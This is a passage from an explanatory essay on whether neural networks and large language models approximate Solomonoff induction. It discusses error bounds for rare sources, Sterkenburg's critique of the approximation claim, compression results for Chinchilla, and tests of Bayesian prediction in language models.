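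Each altered forecast adds at most one bit to the log loss, and a sequence drawn from the mixture reaches it with probability at most $q$, so the total gap is at most $Nq$ bits. But the stream from the chosen source reaches all $N$ of these forecasts, each with a squared error of 1/2. With $q = 2^{-20}$ and a permitted gap of 0.01 bits, $N$ can be 10,485, which gives a total squared error of about 5,240.

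The result matches the upper limit only if $q$ is close to the source's own prior weight. This condition holds for infinitely many sources that print a run of 1s, then a 0, then an equally long string with no short description, and then 0s forever. By the time the endless 0s start, the earlier output has practically identified the source. The ideal mixture then predicts the 0s easily, while the flawed predictor treats thousands of them as coin tosses.

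Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, which they then checked. This construction is short enough to verify by hand. It shows that a network can make such errors and still have a low average loss, but not that real networks make them. Still, of 64 million training sequences, only about 61 would come from a source of weight $2^{-20}$. If the network gave even odds to every bit of that source's 256-bit sequences, its average loss would rise by at most about 0.00024 bits per sequence, so training would only weakly push it to correct the mistake.

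Trainers can reduce the risk by showing an important source more often. If the source in the example makes up 1 per cent of the training data and the network reaches the same $\eta$, the limit on its total error falls from about 11,500 to about 8. Trainers could instead minimise the average square of each sequence's log loss, which penalises rare large losses more. This replaces the term $\eta/w$ with its square root, about 100 for the same numbers, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. But the predictor with the lowest average squared loss is generally not the Bayesian mixture.

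### An approximation of which mixture?

Sterkenburg doubts that calling machine learning an approximation of Solomonoff induction means much, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and limits. For example, a predictor that always forecasts one half counts if the machine's short programs all behave like a fair coin and every other program has a code longer than the limit. The finite mixture then always forecasts one half, yet it approaches a universal mixture as the limits grow.

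He accepts that for a fixed machine, larger limits bring the finite mixture closer to the ideal. But every finite version lacks the universal guarantee, and the ideal gives no reason to prefer one approximation to another for predicting the sequences people will meet in practice. In his view, the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction amounts to little more than "include as many hypotheses as possible".

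His objection is weaker when researchers specify the machine and the limits before they train the network. The claim that the network approximates that mixture can then be tested, and it proved false for Transformers on longer sequences from the sources with short memories. Experiments can measure how the gap depends on architecture, network size and sequence length. Theorems like Li and Teng's show which sources can still have a large gap when the average gap is small.

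Almost any choice of mixture is universal, so the decision about which one to imitate has to rest on knowledge of the tasks. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that their random programs do not necessarily give much weight to tasks people care about, and suggest learning a better way to draw programs. This supports Sterkenburg's advice to examine the assumptions that a learning method makes about its data. The choice also affects the limits on error. If two machines' code lengths differ by at most $c$ bits, training on one machine's prior and testing on the other's can multiply $\eta$ in the average limit by about $4^c$. For $c = 10$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the product is again about 10,500.

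Large language models can't be compared with an exact mixture, because nobody can list the sources behind their training text. Genewein and colleagues rely partly on compression, since any predictor can compress a sequence to about as many bits as its log loss on that sequence. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text, compressed image data to 48.0 per cent of its original size, against 61.7 per cent for PNG. It compressed audio to 21.0 per cent, against 30.3 per cent for FLAC. These figures leave out the space needed to store the model. When that is included, Chinchilla does far worse than the standard formats on the one gigabyte of data tested.

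*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that low log loss does not show that a model weights programs by $2^{-|p|}$. An ordinary compression program can favour strings with simple statistics without finding the short programs that print them. For example, such a compressor finds no pattern in the digits of $\pi$, although a short program prints them. The objection is sound, but a language model could still approximate some other mixture.

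There is also evidence against exact Bayesian behaviour. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's forecast for a later item should not change on average as it reads more items drawn from its own forecasts. Falck and others found systematic violations of this condition in leading language models, which Genewein and colleagues attribute to the gap between real networks and the ideal. This explanation fits the theory, which predicts Bayesian forecasts only at the minimum of the training loss, but it also means that this test alone cannot refute the theory.
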